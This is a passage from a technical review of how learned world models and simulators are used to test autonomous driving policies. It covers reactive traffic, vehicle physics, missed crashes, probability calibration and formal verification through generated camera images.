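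The researchers blame the failures on the generated worlds' lack of physical and causal realism. They may be right, but nobody ran the same planner over the same routes with real or reconstructed images as a control, so the planner's own weaknesses could account for many of the failures. The set-up also made the task harder by allowing new control commands only twice a second and shrinking images to 224 by 400 pixels. The differences between world models are more informative, because the rest of the set-up stayed the same. The planner got about twice as far in scenes from RLGF, the best model, as in scenes from MagicDrive. A crash count from such a test therefore depends heavily on which model generated the images, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a property of the planner.

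### Changing only the image simulator

NVIDIA compared OmniDreams with NuRec, its reconstruction-based simulator, on 501 scenes, using a control that WorldLens lacks. Each 20-second drive began from the same state in both simulators, with the same traffic and vehicle physics. Any difference in the results must therefore come from the images or from chance.

Three of the four policies were versions of the driving model Alpamayo 1.5, with four, two and one cameras. The fourth was a smaller policy that NVIDIA had built from OmniDreams itself. Both simulators ranked the smaller policy best by total collisions and road departures, followed by Alpamayo with four cameras, two cameras and one. NVIDIA concludes that OmniDreams is a "faithful proxy for closed-loop policy evaluation".

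The evidence for that is weak. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, so a chance match would be fairly unlikely. But three of the policies differ only in how many cameras they have, and almost any usable simulator should show that a policy drives worse with fewer cameras. NVIDIA also shows the incident rates only in a bar chart, without the values or their uncertainty.

A related test gives an idea of their size. On 574 scenes, with ten plans a second, the collision rate was 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5 and 4.2% for the policy built from OmniDreams. Most were rear collisions (5.3% and 3.0%), which are common when simulated traffic fails to brake for the tested car. The rates for frontal collisions, where the tested car is more likely to be at fault, were 1.0% and 0.9%, a difference of about one crash at most if each policy drove each scene once.

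Even perfect agreement between the two simulators would not show that either agrees with the road, because they share everything except the images. If AlpaSim let the car brake 20% harder than a real one can, both simulators would miss the same crashes and their results would still agree closely. NVIDIA argues that NuRec can stand in for reality because it closely reproduces the original recording. That is a fair argument about images near the recorded path, but it doesn't cover the traffic or the physics. The four-metre limit on counted incidents would also have excluded a crash by a policy that swerved across two lanes.

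### How the simulated car moves

AlpaSim calculates the tested car's movement separately, while models such as Vista and Epona generate it as part of the video. The drift figures for these video models measure how well they follow commands, but don't measure whether a real car could carry them out.

*VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares generated motion with a detailed vehicle model. The team connected CARLA, which draws the scene, to CarSim, an engineering program that calculates tyre forces, suspension movement and shifts in weight. They recorded every combination of five vehicles, four levels of road grip, three manoeuvres, four speeds, 14 places and three lighting conditions, for a total of 10,080 set-ups. Two clips can therefore differ only in road grip, which is nearly impossible to arrange with ordinary recordings.

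The camera sits rigidly on the vehicle, so a program can work out from the video how the body moves, including how far it leans in a turn or dips under braking. The benchmark then scores the path, the speeds and angles, and the dynamics. One of the dynamics checks uses the limit that tyre grip places on acceleration:

√(aₓ² + a_y²) ≤ μg

Here aₓ is the acceleration along the road, a_y the acceleration to the side, μ the grip between tyre and road, and g gravity. The same limit sets the shortest stopping distance, v²/(2μg). At 50 km/h, a car needs about 12 m to stop on dry asphalt (μ = 0.8) and about 49 m on packed snow (μ = 0.2), not counting reaction time. If a world model trained mostly on dry roads generates a 15 m stop on snow, the video may look smooth, and the tester will record a safe stop where a real car would have hit the obstacle.

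The other dynamics checks compare matched clips. When only the grip changes, the generated motion should change in the right direction and by the right amount, and it should follow the right trend across all four levels.

Ten of the 12 video models tested came within 20% of the reference for the path. None reached 92% of the reference for dynamics, and picture quality was only weakly related to how well a model reproduced vehicle motion. These percentages combine several measures, so a score of 90% does not mean that stopping distances are accurate to within 10%. The reference is also a simulation, produced with CarSim, although engineers have validated its vehicle model. The clips show the vehicle from outside, a view that driving policies never get. The benchmark is good evidence that a correct path does not imply correct physics, but it does not measure how far a particular simulated stop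 is from a real one.

The practical remedy is to calculate the tested car's motion with a vehicle physics model and use the network only to generate images, as AlpaSim's design allows. Simulated stopping distances then depend on a model that engineers can check against track tests.

### How other drivers respond

Replayed traffic makes other drivers look much more aggressive than they are, as Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*. Their challenge is a public competition for learned traffic models, which should respond to the tested car. The scoring works as follows:

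1. The model receives the start of a recorded scene and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds, with up to 128 road users in each, as *ECoSim* (2026) summarises the rules.
2. A program measures nine features of each road user's behaviour. Four describe its motion (speed, acceleration and their equivalents for turning), three its relation to others (distance to the nearest object, time to collision and actual collisions), and two its position on the road.
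3. For each feature, the program builds a histogram from the 32 versions and reads off p, the probability that the model gave to what the road user did in the recording.
4. It takes −log p, averages over time, and combines the nine features into one weighted score.

If 16 of the 32 versions put a car in the same speed range as the recording, p is 0.5 and −log p is about 0.7. If only one version does, p is about 0.03 and −log p is about 3.5. The method allows for chance, because a model can generate futures that did not happen and still score well if it gives the real one a reasonable probability.

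However, the model controls every vehicle during scoring, including the one that stands in for the tested car, whereas in a safety test an outside policy drives that car. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of losing this control. They ran 4,393 scenes twice, first with the model driving every vehicle and then with the tested car following its recorded path. In one scene, the model drove the car through a junction without slowing, but in the recording the car had stopped when the light turned yellow. When the researchers replayed that stop, the simulated car behind did not react and drove into it.

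They called the traffic "confused" if a scene's realism score dropped by more than 0.05, the gap at the time between the top model on the public leaderboard and TrafficBots.

| Traffic model | Standard realism score (higher is better) | Scenes with confused traffic |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP has a better standard score than TrafficBots but was confused more than twice as often. SMART did best on both measures, so a high standard score can accompany good reactions but doesn't guarantee them. The standard score also covers only selected road users, who may not be the ones that influence the tested car. When Schofield and colleagues added the road users that do influence it, confusion in TrafficBots rose from 16.7% to 24.8%.

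The researchers attribute the confusion to a training method that also helps reduce drift. TrafficBots and GUMP train on their own rollouts, which helps against compounding errors, but every vehicle in those rollouts behaves as the model predicts. SMART trains only on recorded histories. When the researchers retrained TrafficBots with a 10% chance that any vehicle would follow its recording instead of the model, confusion fell from 16.7% to 7.2%, and the realism score barely changed (0.662 to 0.655). Training therefore causes at least part of the problem.

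Simulated traffic still copes most easily when the tested car follows its recorded path, because the real traffic responded to that path. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) test harder cases in *ReactSim-Bench*. They used a planner to generate drives that depart from the recording, filtered out impossible ones and checked the rest by hand. This left 2,636 scenes in which the tested car turns another way, shifts sideways, or drives faster or slower than the human did. If the other vehicles replay their recordings, at least one hits the tested car in 83% of these scenes.

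The benchmark can't compare the simulated reactions with real ones, because nobody recorded how real drivers would have responded. Instead, it counts collisions that are the simulated drivers' fault, near misses, departures from the road and impossible movements. A traffic model in which everyone brakes early and gives way would score very well, but it would also make an aggressive driving policy look safe. The same problem affects *ReactDrive* (2026), a video model designed to generate reactions to changed manoeuvres. It produced fewer frames with a suspected collision than its competitors, but this is an improvement only if real drivers would have avoided those collisions. Human viewers also preferred its reactions.

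Unrealistic traffic can also change which policy looks best. Hagedorn and colleagues (2025) tested many planners with a learned traffic model in place of simple rule-based traffic, according to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026). The planners' scores fell by different amounts, and their ranking changed. The 2026 paper suggests that part of the drop comes from scoring rules that reward staying close to the human driver's path, which is harder to follow once other drivers react.

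### Actions that are missing from the logs

All these errors are likely to get worse when the policy does something that human drivers rarely do. A world model learns from logs, which only show what happened after the actions drivers took. Training minimises the average error over the recorded combinations of situation and action, so errors on combinations missing from the logs don't count. The model's predictions for those combinations depend on how the network extrapolates. More recordings of ordinary driving do little to solve this action-coverage problem, and a test on held-out recordings can't detect it, because the held-out recordings have the same gap.

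Suppose a van pulls out of a driveway in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road. In the logs, nearly every driver brakes immediately. The tested policy hesitates, then swerves when the van is 12 m away. The car has less than 0.9 seconds to move 2 m sideways, which requires a sideways acceleration of about 5.4 m/s². With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the tyres can provide at most 4.9 m/s², so a real car would slide into the van.

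A world model might generate the stop that usually follows such a scene and ignore the steering. Or it might move the view 2 m to the left without any regard for grip. It might even generate an empty lane to swerve into, because the drivers in its training data mostly changed lanes when there was room. In each case the simulated car avoids the van, and the tester learns nothing about the real one. (Why models so often leave out the collision itself is a separate problem.)

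### Adding unsafe driving from a conventional simulator

Developers can't have cars swerve dangerously on real roads to collect data, but they can produce as many such swerves as they like in the CARLA simulator. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) combined 4 million clips of online driving video and 85,000 clips of carefully labelled human driving with 88,000 clips from CARLA. About half of the CARLA clips show hazardous driving, which the team generated by choosing steering and speed at random. They hoped the model would learn from real video what streets look like and from CARLA what happens after a bad action.

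ReSim tested its model on 540 clips from Waymo's public dataset, which the model had not trained on. A separate network estimated the car's path from each generated video, and the error was the distance between that path and the one the car should have taken. On real video, the estimator's own error was 0.58. On generated video, ReSim's error was 0.86 when its training included simulated clips from CARLA and 1.18 when it didn't, compared with 1.89 for Vista. The simulated clips therefore helped the model follow even ordinary human driving on real streets, although they look like a computer game.

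The evidence on dangerous actions is weaker because Yang and colleagues did not measure path error for them. Instead, they showed 15 people videos from Vista and two versions of ReSim, with and without the CARLA clips. Each person answered 40 questions about which video looked most realistic and which followed the commanded path best. The full version of ReSim ranked first on both. But viewers are much better at judging whether a car left the road than whether it did so at the right speed.

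The researchers also tested whether ReSim could help choose between two policies. They picked 300 scenes in which one policy failed and the other succeeded, generated a video of each planned path, and had a second network score the videos. On their own, the policies scored about 47 out of 100. Choosing with ReSim raised this to 74.1, compared with 69.7 without the CARLA clips and 94.2 for a perfect choice. Averaging the two paths gave 66.8, so much of the gain did not require a world model.

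The new risk is that ReSim learns CARLA's mistakes along with its hazards. It learned about skids and crashes largely from a game engine whose vehicle model, as Wang, Du and colleagues note, is not meant as a reference for vehicle dynamics. It learned how other drivers react to a swerve from CARLA's traffic. A tester using CARLA can see that the street is artificial and treat the result with caution, but ReSim shows the same behaviour on a realistic street, where mistakes are much harder to spot. The network that scored the videos has the same weakness, since it was trained only on CARLA clips to predict CARLA's penalties.

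Random steering also doesn't fully represent the actions of a policy that swerves late to avoid an obstacle, because that policy's path depends on where the obstacle is. Developers could collect more relevant examples by running the tested policy in CARLA and adding its failures to the training data, though these examples would still use CARLA's physics.

ReSim also can't yet properly test a late swerve in closed loop. It generates four seconds of video at a time from a path the policy has already chosen. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 56 m in that time, so it will have passed or hit the van before the policy receives another image.

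## Collisions that the models fail to predict and probabilities they get wrong

Driving world models learn almost entirely from drives that ended safely. Crashes are rare, and the drivers who record training data usually brake or steer in time, so even recordings of dangerous moments normally show the danger passing within a few seconds. A model trained on these recordings will tend to predict that a pedestrian will step back or a closing gap will reopen.

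*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, calls this survivorship bias. Unlike the action-coverage problem, it can cause a model to miss a crash even when the car drives exactly as a person would, because the logs contain no such crash.

### Real crashes that turn into safe drives

The researchers took 100 dashcam videos from MM-AU, a public collection of accident footage. The car with the camera crashes in every video, so a perfect model would predict a collision every time. They started predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. At each starting point, each model received one image from that moment and the path the car really took, but no information about how other road users would move, and generated one 25-frame video. Human reviewers, who didn't know which model had produced which video, judged whether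 each one showed a collision.

When started half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes, and GEM, a similar video model from 2025, did so in 12%. A third model, which the researchers had retrained on crash footage, reached 86%. With 100 scenes, the 95% interval for Vista is about 5 to 16%, so sampling error is far too small to explain the gap. Compounding error can't explain it either, since half a second is well within even Vista's usable horizon of 1.6 seconds.

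The test was hard because the models had only one image and had to guess whether a van at the junction was waiting or pulling out. But it may have been too easy in another respect, because the recorded path could reveal the crash. The videos cover about four seconds, so in the half-second test most of the path lies after the impact. A path that ends abruptly suggests that something went wrong, and the retrained model had learned from crash videos with such paths. A policy's planned path would not contain this hint, so the 86% may be higher than a tester would get in practice.

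In the videos without a collision, the crash disappeared in one of four ways:

- The simulated car left the path it was supposed to follow, for example by stopping early.
- The other vehicle moved at the same speed as the car, or the whole scene froze, so the gap never closed.
- The other road user changed speed or direction.
- The other road user vanished.

The first was the most common in both Vista and GEM, and the first two together accounted for nearly two-thirds of all scenes. In one clip, a van crosses the car's path and they collide. In Vista's prediction the van vanishes, and in GEM's the car stops. In another clip, the car runs into the vehicle ahead. Vista's prediction keeps them a constant distance apart, and in GEM's the vehicle ahead accelerates away.

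When a car leaves its commanded path, the model is also failing to follow actions, and Vista follows actions poorly in ordinary driving too. Some of the missing crashes may therefore have little to do with survivorship bias. The researchers did not measure how often the models strayed from the path when no crash was coming, which would have helped separate the two causes.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. AlpaSim tracks every position, so the car can't stop early unnoticed and a van can't vanish from the record. But the simulation still needs a way to determine how the van moves, and a traffic model trained on the same safe recordings may make the van give way.

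*AD-R1* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) had already described this bias in another type of driving model, which predicts which small blocks of space around the car are occupied rather than predicting images. When the planned path led towards a pedestrian, the pedestrian might be missing from the prediction, and when it led onto a lawn, the model might predict road in place of the grass.

### Retraining on crash footage

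The Wisconsin researchers built their model from Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator. They trained it on 7,700 ordinary clips from nuScenes and 7,939 clips from MM-AU, 6,194 of which showed crashes. Because most driving is straight ahead, they repeated each clip containing a turn five times. Crash clips then made up 41% of the training samples, a far higher share than on real roads.

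They also changed what the training rewards. Normal training gives every part of the image the same weight, so errors in the sky and the road surface count for far more in total than errors in a distant pedestrian. The new training gives each part of the image a weight of

W = 1 + A

where A is large inside boxes drawn around other road users and close to zero elsewhere. The boxes also serve as an optional input that tells the model where a road user will go. During training, the researchers often removed them from a random frame onwards, so that the model also learned to predict movements by itself. It received no boxes in the crash test.

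The paper reports the effect of the extra weight only on how well generated road users follow prescribed movements, so it is unclear how much of the rise to 86% came from the weighting and how much from the crash footage.

A model trained on so many crashes might generate them even when nothing goes wrong, so the researchers also ran all three models on uneventful clips. On 100 such clips from nuScenes, no model generated a collision in more than 1%. On 50 from MM-AU, the retrained model did so in 8%, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. The MM-AU clips are the harder test because the model could have learned that dashcam footage ends in a crash. The large difference between 8% and 86% shows that it responds to the events in the scene. But 8% is only four of the 50 clips, and the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 19%.

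Yan and colleagues, who worked with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, made their crashes artificially. They took a safe recording, bent the car's path towards the road edge, a wall or another vehicle, and recalculated which space would be occupied as seen from the new path. This shows the model several outcomes from the same starting point, which crash footage can't do because each real crash happened with only one set of actions. However, the other road users keep to their recorded movements even as a car heads for them. The recalculation also changes only the point of view, so the model learns where a collision would occur but nothing about the impact.

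### How a plausible crash count can be wrong

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenes, of which 20 would truly end in a crash. This 2% is an illustrative figure, far above the rate in normal traffic. The table applies the rates from the half-second test and the uneventful MM-AU clips:

| | Reality | Vista (finds 9%, false rate 2%) | Retrained model (finds 86%, false rate 8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in the 20 dangerous scenes | 20 | 1.8 | 17.2 |
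| Crashes in the 980 safe scenes | 0 | 19.6 | 78.4 |
| Total | 20 | 21.4 | 95.6 |

Vista's crash total is almost exactly right, but only by coincidence. It misses 18 of the 20 real crashes and generates about 20 in scenes where no crash would happen. A developer who checked only the overall rate would wrongly conclude that the simulator was accurate. The retrained model finds 17 of the 20 crashes but overestimates the crash rate almost fivefold.

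If p is the true share of scenes that end in a crash, r the share of those crashes that the model finds (its recall), and f the share of safe scenes in which it generates a false one, then

simulated crash rate = r·p + f·(1 − p)

When crashes are rare, the second term, false crashes, makes up most of the total. In the example, the retrained model would bring the total down from 96 to 27 if it cut the false rate from 8% to 1%, the upper figure from the nuScenes test. But if only one scene in 100,000 ended in a crash, a 1% false rate would still produce about 1,000 false crashes for each real one, and better recall would barely change the total.

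The same errors affect comparisons between two versions of a policy. Suppose the new version crashes in 40 of the 1,000 scenes instead of 20, and r and f stay the same. Vista's count rises from 21.4 to 22.8, but random variation alone would typically shift it by about five, so the developer couldn't tell that the new version crashes twice as often. The retrained model's count rises more clearly, from 96 to 111, but random variation of about ten in each count could still hide the difference. To turn either count into a real crash rate, the developer would need to know r and f for that policy and traffic, which requires real test drives.

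False crashes are less of a problem in a search for failures, because engineers can re-enact each one on a track and discard those that don't happen. In the example, they would re-enact 96 scenes from the retrained model and find 17 real failures, or 21 scenes from Vista and find about two. Re-enacting false crashes wastes time, but a missed crash may go unnoticed until the car is on the road. An algorithm that searches for crashes may also do worse than in this example, since it will favor scenes where the model generates false ones.

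### Choosing between two actions

A planner that uses a world model to choose between paths, as in the ReSim test, needs the dangerous path to look worse than the safe one, but the crash rate doesn't have to be accurate. If the model leaves out the crash, the dangerous path may look better because the car makes more progress.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested this on 200 NAVSIM scenes in which two driving policies proposed different paths and only one succeeded. A world model generated a video of each path. A program detected the road users in the video, estimated their distance from the car, and sharply reduced that path's score if any came within half a metre. The paths chosen using Vista had an average NAVSIM score of 0.637, compared with 0.783 for those chosen using the retrained model. Always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959, and choosing at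 random would have scored about 0.48 to 0.58. The gain would be smaller in everyday driving, where the two paths are often equally good.

The researchers then tried the method on images from a real vehicle. On a closed route in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, they pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart in front of a Ford E-Transit van, which a person drove at about 2 to 4 m/s (7 to 14 km/h). The six trials varied in whether there was snow, whether the dummy wore dark or purple clothing, and whether it was in view or came out from behind a parked vehicle. From each trial, the researchers picked five images taken before the dummy began to cross and five taken while the driver was braking. For each image, the world model compared driving on with braking, and the researchers counted the driver's action as correct.

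| | Before the crossing (correct: drive on) | During the crossing (correct: brake) |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 100% | 30% |
| Retrained model | 90% | 100% |

Always driving on would score 100% and 0%, so Vista was only slightly better than no world model. In one example, Vista's video kept the dummy at a constant distance while the van drove towards it. The retrained model's three errors were all on the last image before the crossing began, when its decision to brake came slightly too early.

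This is encouraging, but it is far from a test of a working safety system. The model never controlled the van and couldn't have, because it took 23 seconds to generate one video, during which the van would have travelled 46 to 92 metres. The 60 images come from only six short drives with one kind of hazard at low speed, so they provide much less evidence than 60 separate events would. The driver was already braking in the second set of images, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have detected the danger as early as a person did. The test also used a single front camera, so the model could not have detected a hazard coming from the side.

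### The same bias in robots

Robot world models show a similar bias, because researchers train them mainly on successful demonstrations. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the videos these models generate show failure when the models are given actions that should fail, such as gripping a cup too weakly. After further training on demonstrations, one model, DreamDojo, completed normal tasks far more often, but its score for showing failures fell from 48.7 to 23.1 out of 100. A version with seven times as many parameters scored 12.8.

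Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, reduced the bias toward predicting success by changing part of a successful sequence of actions, running the changed sequence in a simulator or on a real robot, and training the model on the result. On one set of simulated tasks, the share of failures that the model had rated likely to succeed fell from 80% to between 30% and 43%, depending on the training run. On a real robot arm, a related measure fell from 90% to 33%. But in the simulated tasks, the share of successful actions that the model labeled as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

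Xu and colleagues also show that a less optimistic model isn't necessarily better. On another set of tasks, the model rated only 2.5% of failures as likely successes, but it also rated 99% of successes as failures. Similarly, a driving model that generated a crash in every scene would find 100% of real crashes but be useless for estimating a crash rate, finding particular failures or choosing a path.

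The model also learned to tell good actions from bad far better when it trained on failures made by altering a successful sequence than when it trained on the same number of failures that a robot policy had produced by itself. If this holds for driving, training on dashcam crashes may not be enough, and models may also need to learn what would have happened if the driver had braked.

### Do the predicted futures have the right odds?

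The crash tests used one video per scene, so they can't show whether a model gives a crash the right probability. If the driver ahead brakes hard one time in ten in a given kind of situation, about one in ten generated videos of it should show hard braking. A model can get this proportion wrong even when each video looks realistic.

*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) had six general video models generate 32 videos each of dice rolls, roulette spins and similar events, for which the correct proportions of outcomes are known. The models tended to produce a few outcomes much too often, and in the dice videos from Google's Veo 3.1, the same number came up every time.

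Traffic has no such known odds, because every recorded situation happened only once. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOddsBench*, get round this with a method that weather forecasters use. It works as follows:

1. A world model receives up to two seconds of recorded video and generates 16 different versions of the next six seconds.
2. A program measures the same quantity in each version, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead after four seconds.
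3. The program measures that quantity in the real recording too. Before doing so, it passes the real video through the model's own compression, so that real and generated images have the same flaws.
4. It sorts the 17 values and notes the rank of the real one, breaking ties at random.

If the model's probabilities are right, the real value is one more draw from the same distribution as the 16 samples, so it is equally likely to take any position when the 17 values are sorted. It has a 1/17 chance of being the smallest and a 1/17 chance of being the largest, so it should fall outside the range of the samples in 2/17 of cases, or 11.8%.

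The rank should be uniform whatever the true odds are, both on an empty road, where the distance may be almost certain, and at a busy junction, where it may vary by 30 metres. Liu and colleagues could therefore combine 200 situations from Argoverse 2, a public collection of drives in US cities, even though each situation happened only once. They tested eleven models, seven built for driving and four general ones. The real outcome fell outside the range of the samples in 28 to 61% of cases.

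| Model | Real outcome outside all 16 samples | Spread ratio | Improvement on a forecast that ignores the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct odds | 11.8% | 1 | Highest possible |
| Orbis 2 | 28.0% | 0.76 | 56% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 29.5% | 0.70 | 45% |
| Epona | 49.5% | 0.57 | 26% |
| Vista | 51.2% | 0.49 | −17% |
| VaViM | 54.5% | 0.36 | −30% |
| DriveLaW-Video | 61.2% | 0.42 | 12% |

The spread ratio is the average difference between two of a model's samples, divided by the average difference between a sample and reality. A ratio below 1 means the samples resemble one another more than they resemble what happened. This can happen because the samples vary too little or because they are all off in the same direction. Orbis 2 put the vehicle ahead too far away about as often as too close, so its main fault is too little variety. Epona tended to put the vehicle too far away, while Vista tended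 to put it too close.

Too little variety matters most for rare events. Suppose the real distance to the vehicle ahead follows a bell curve, and the model has the right average but only 64% of the real spread, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.76. In reality, the distance would be at least two standard deviations shorter than average in 2.3% of cases. The model would produce distances that short in only 0.09% of cases, about 26 times too rarely. It would produce distances at least three real standard deviations shorter than average about 1,000 times too rarely. The bell curve is an assumption, but with any similar distribution the simulation would miss the most dangerous situations.

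Little of this comes from errors building up over a long rollout. In every model except Cosmos3-Nano, the real distance to the vehicle ahead fell outside the samples in at least 20% of cases within the first 0.4 seconds. Five models, including Vista and Epona, also got the car's own speed wrong almost from the start. Vista had only a single image to estimate it from. Only Cosmos3-Nano's errors resemble compounding error, with its share of misses for the distance ahead rising from 8% after 0.4 seconds to 30% after four seconds.

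When a model's predictions are too narrow, a tester who samples from it to estimate a failure rate exposes the policy to too few drivers who brake hard or cut in sharply. It is hard to guess whether the estimated rate will be too high or too low, because a model that puts the vehicle ahead too close may create some crashes while its lack of variety removes others.

Repeated sampling may never produce the dangerous event. In one case Liu and colleagues chose to illustrate this failure, the vehicle ahead braked in reality but in none of Orbis 2's 16 futures. Engineers can avoid this by prescribing the movement. When the Wisconsin researchers used boxes to make road users swerve into the car's path, vehicles in their retrained model moved sideways by about 0.96 m for every metre prescribed, and pedestrians by 0.84 m. The model can then show what would happen if someone swerved, but the probability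 of the swerve must be estimated separately.

A planner that weighs small risks against delays can choose badly when the model's probabilities are wrong. For example, it may follow the vehicle ahead too closely because almost none of the generated futures show that vehicle braking hard.

The benchmark does not measure crashes, and none of its tests are closed-loop. The models had no information about the driver's next actions, so part of their error comes from mispredicting the driver's intentions. In a closed-loop test, the policy supplies the car's actions, so errors in the car's own motion could be smaller. Measurement error is a less serious concern, although the program misjudged the distance ahead by a median of 1.3 m. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real outcome with one of the model's own samples, the ranks were close to uniform, as they should be.

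### How a forecast can pass while ignoring the scene

A model could pass the rank test without using the camera images. For example, the vehicle ahead might stop and end up 5 m away in half of the recorded situations, and drive on and end up 40 m away in the other half, with the traffic light showing which will happen. A forecast that ignores the images would give 5 m and 40 m an equal chance every time. Over many situations, the real outcomes are split the same way, so their ranks among the forecast's samples are uniform. The forecast would therefore pass the test even though it gives the vehicle ahead a 50% chance of driving through every red light.

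Weather forecasters call this a climatological forecast, after the practice of predicting tomorrow's weather from the average for the time of year. To detect it, Liu and colleagues use a score that compares each predicted distribution with the outcome of that particular scene. They express the result as an improvement on the climatological forecast:

improvement = (I − D) / (U + I)

U is the uncertainty that remains even with the true odds for the scene, I is how much knowing the scene reduces uncertainty about the outcome, and D is how far the model's odds are from the true ones. A model that ignores the scene has D equal to I, so its improvement is zero. The improvement is largest when the model's odds are correct and D is zero, but it stays below 100% as long as the future is uncertain.

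Nine of the eleven models did better than the climatological forecast, which ignores the scene, so they do use the images even though their probabilities are wrong. Vista and VaViM did worse than that forecast when averaged over the quantities tested.

A forecast that doesn't depend on the scene could still give the right overall frequency of hard braking, but only for the mix of situations in the recordings. If a new policy drives faster or chooses busier roads, it meets a different mix, but the forecast stays the same. Such a forecast also can't help find the scenes in which a policy fails, or give a planner a higher risk for continuing at one junction than at another.

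## What a formal proof through a learned simulator establishes

A formal proof covers every outcome the model can produce, however unlikely, so it doesn't depend on the model's probabilities. But it applies only to the system the engineer specified, in which a surrogate replaces the camera.

Engineers need the surrogate because nobody can specify which images a real camera might record. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of checking that a network recognises every image of a car five metres ahead. Those images depend on the other car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road, so the set has no mathematical description. If a trained generator network produces the images, the set is everything the generator can output for a distance of five metres.

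These surrogates are far smaller than models such as OmniDreams, and they replace only the camera. Hand-written equations compute the car's motion. The network generates each image from the car's state, not from earlier images, so one faulty image doesn't corrupt the next, unlike in a video model that predicts from its own frames.

### From one state to a set of states

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, verify an emergency braking system that Cai and colleagues had used before them. A car approaches a stationary obstacle. Its state consists of the distance to the obstacle, d, and its speed, v. One step lasts 0.05 seconds:

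1. The surrogate turns the state into an image of 32 × 32 pixels.
2. A perception network estimates the distance from the image.
3. A controller turns the estimated distance and the true speed into a braking command u between 0 and 1.
4. Two equations give the next state:

d′ = d − 0.05v

v′ = v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u)

With the brake fully on, the car decelerates at 7.93 m/s². If it is 20 m from the obstacle, moving at 15 m/s, and the controller brakes at 90%, then in the next state it is 19.25 m away and moving at 14.63 m/s.

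A proof runs the same loop on a whole set of states. Akinwande and colleagues divide all distances up to 60 m and all speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. For the cell from 19.8 to 20.4 m and 15.0 to 15.3 m/s, a verification program computes pixel ranges that together cover every image the surrogate can generate there. It passes these ranges through the perception network and the controller to get a range of braking commands. If that range is 0.8 to 1, the next distance lies between 19.04 and 19.65 m and the next speed between 14.60 and 14.96 m/s. These two ranges form a rectangle, which is the starting set for the next step, and the chain of rectangles contains the reachable set.

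The program then checks two properties. The avoid property requires that no state in the chain is unsafe, which here means a distance of zero or less. The reach property requires that every drive enters a goal set in time, which here means coming to a standstill within 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. The braking system needs both, because a car still moving after 11.9 seconds may hit the obstacle a second later, and a car can come to a standstill after a crash.

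### How the bounds grow, and how to tighten them

The rectangle in the example is larger than the true set. It includes an impossible state, a car at 19.04 m travelling at 14.60 m/s. A car gets that close in one step only if it started at 15.3 m/s, and even full braking would slow it to no less than 14.90 m/s. Including impossible states is called over-approximation. The next step starts from these states as well, so the excess grows.

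The networks add more of it. Many of their units output the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the input x can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, the program encloses the bent curve of outputs y between two straight lines:

αx ≤ y ≤ 0.75(x + 1)

Any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, so the program can search for the slopes that make the final range narrowest.

Cai and colleagues' method could not prove any cell safe because it over-approximated the reachable set, expanding it to whole grid cells after each step. A car almost 60 m from the obstacle and barely moving advances by at most 1.5 cm in a step, but if that takes it across a cell boundary, the method had to include the entire neighbouring cell. Over many steps, these expansions extended the set to the obstacle.

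Cai and colleagues improved the verification by joining two or three steps into one large network and expanding the set only at the end. With three steps, they proved 2,669 cells safe, found crashes in another 3,463 through simulation, and left 3,868 undecided. They then let the controller act ten times a second instead of twenty. This made the system easier to verify, reducing the undecided share from 38.7% to 7.4%, but also less safe, since braking got slightly worse and crashes occurred in 1.7% more cells.

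Akinwande and colleagues apply several methods to each cell, starting with a cheap one:

1. They simulate 5,000 random combinations of starting state and image conditions. If one ends in a crash, the whole cell counts as failed.
2. Otherwise, the program computes the reachable set forwards and adjusts the slopes of the enclosing lines.
3. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the cell into smaller ones, usually up to 6 × 6, and every piece has to pass.
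4. For the pieces that remain, it joins several steps into one network, as Cai and colleagues did.
5. Finally, it works backwards from the obstacle and computes a set containing every state from which the car could still crash in the time left. If the forward set at some step lies wholly outside this set, the car is safe.

### Three kinds of surrogate camera

The idea of verifying a controller through generated images goes back to *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021). The controller steered a small aircraft along a runway at 5 m/s using 8 × 16 pixel images from a flight simulator. To model these images, Katz and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Their generator took the aircraft's state and two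 random numbers, called latents, that stood for everything else that might vary. They proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway from most starting positions, and that it would settle near the centre line within 16 seconds from anywhere on the runway if its heading error was below ten degrees.

The latents have no physical meaning, so nobody knows what range of values a proof should cover. Katz and colleagues trained with values from −1 to 1 but verified only −0.8 to 0.8, because values near the edges gave faulty images. For the braking system, Cai and colleagues trained with four latents drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 but verified only values between −0.01 and 0.01. Four random draws from that curve would all land in the verified range about four times in a billion. The proof therefore covers little more than one image for each distance.

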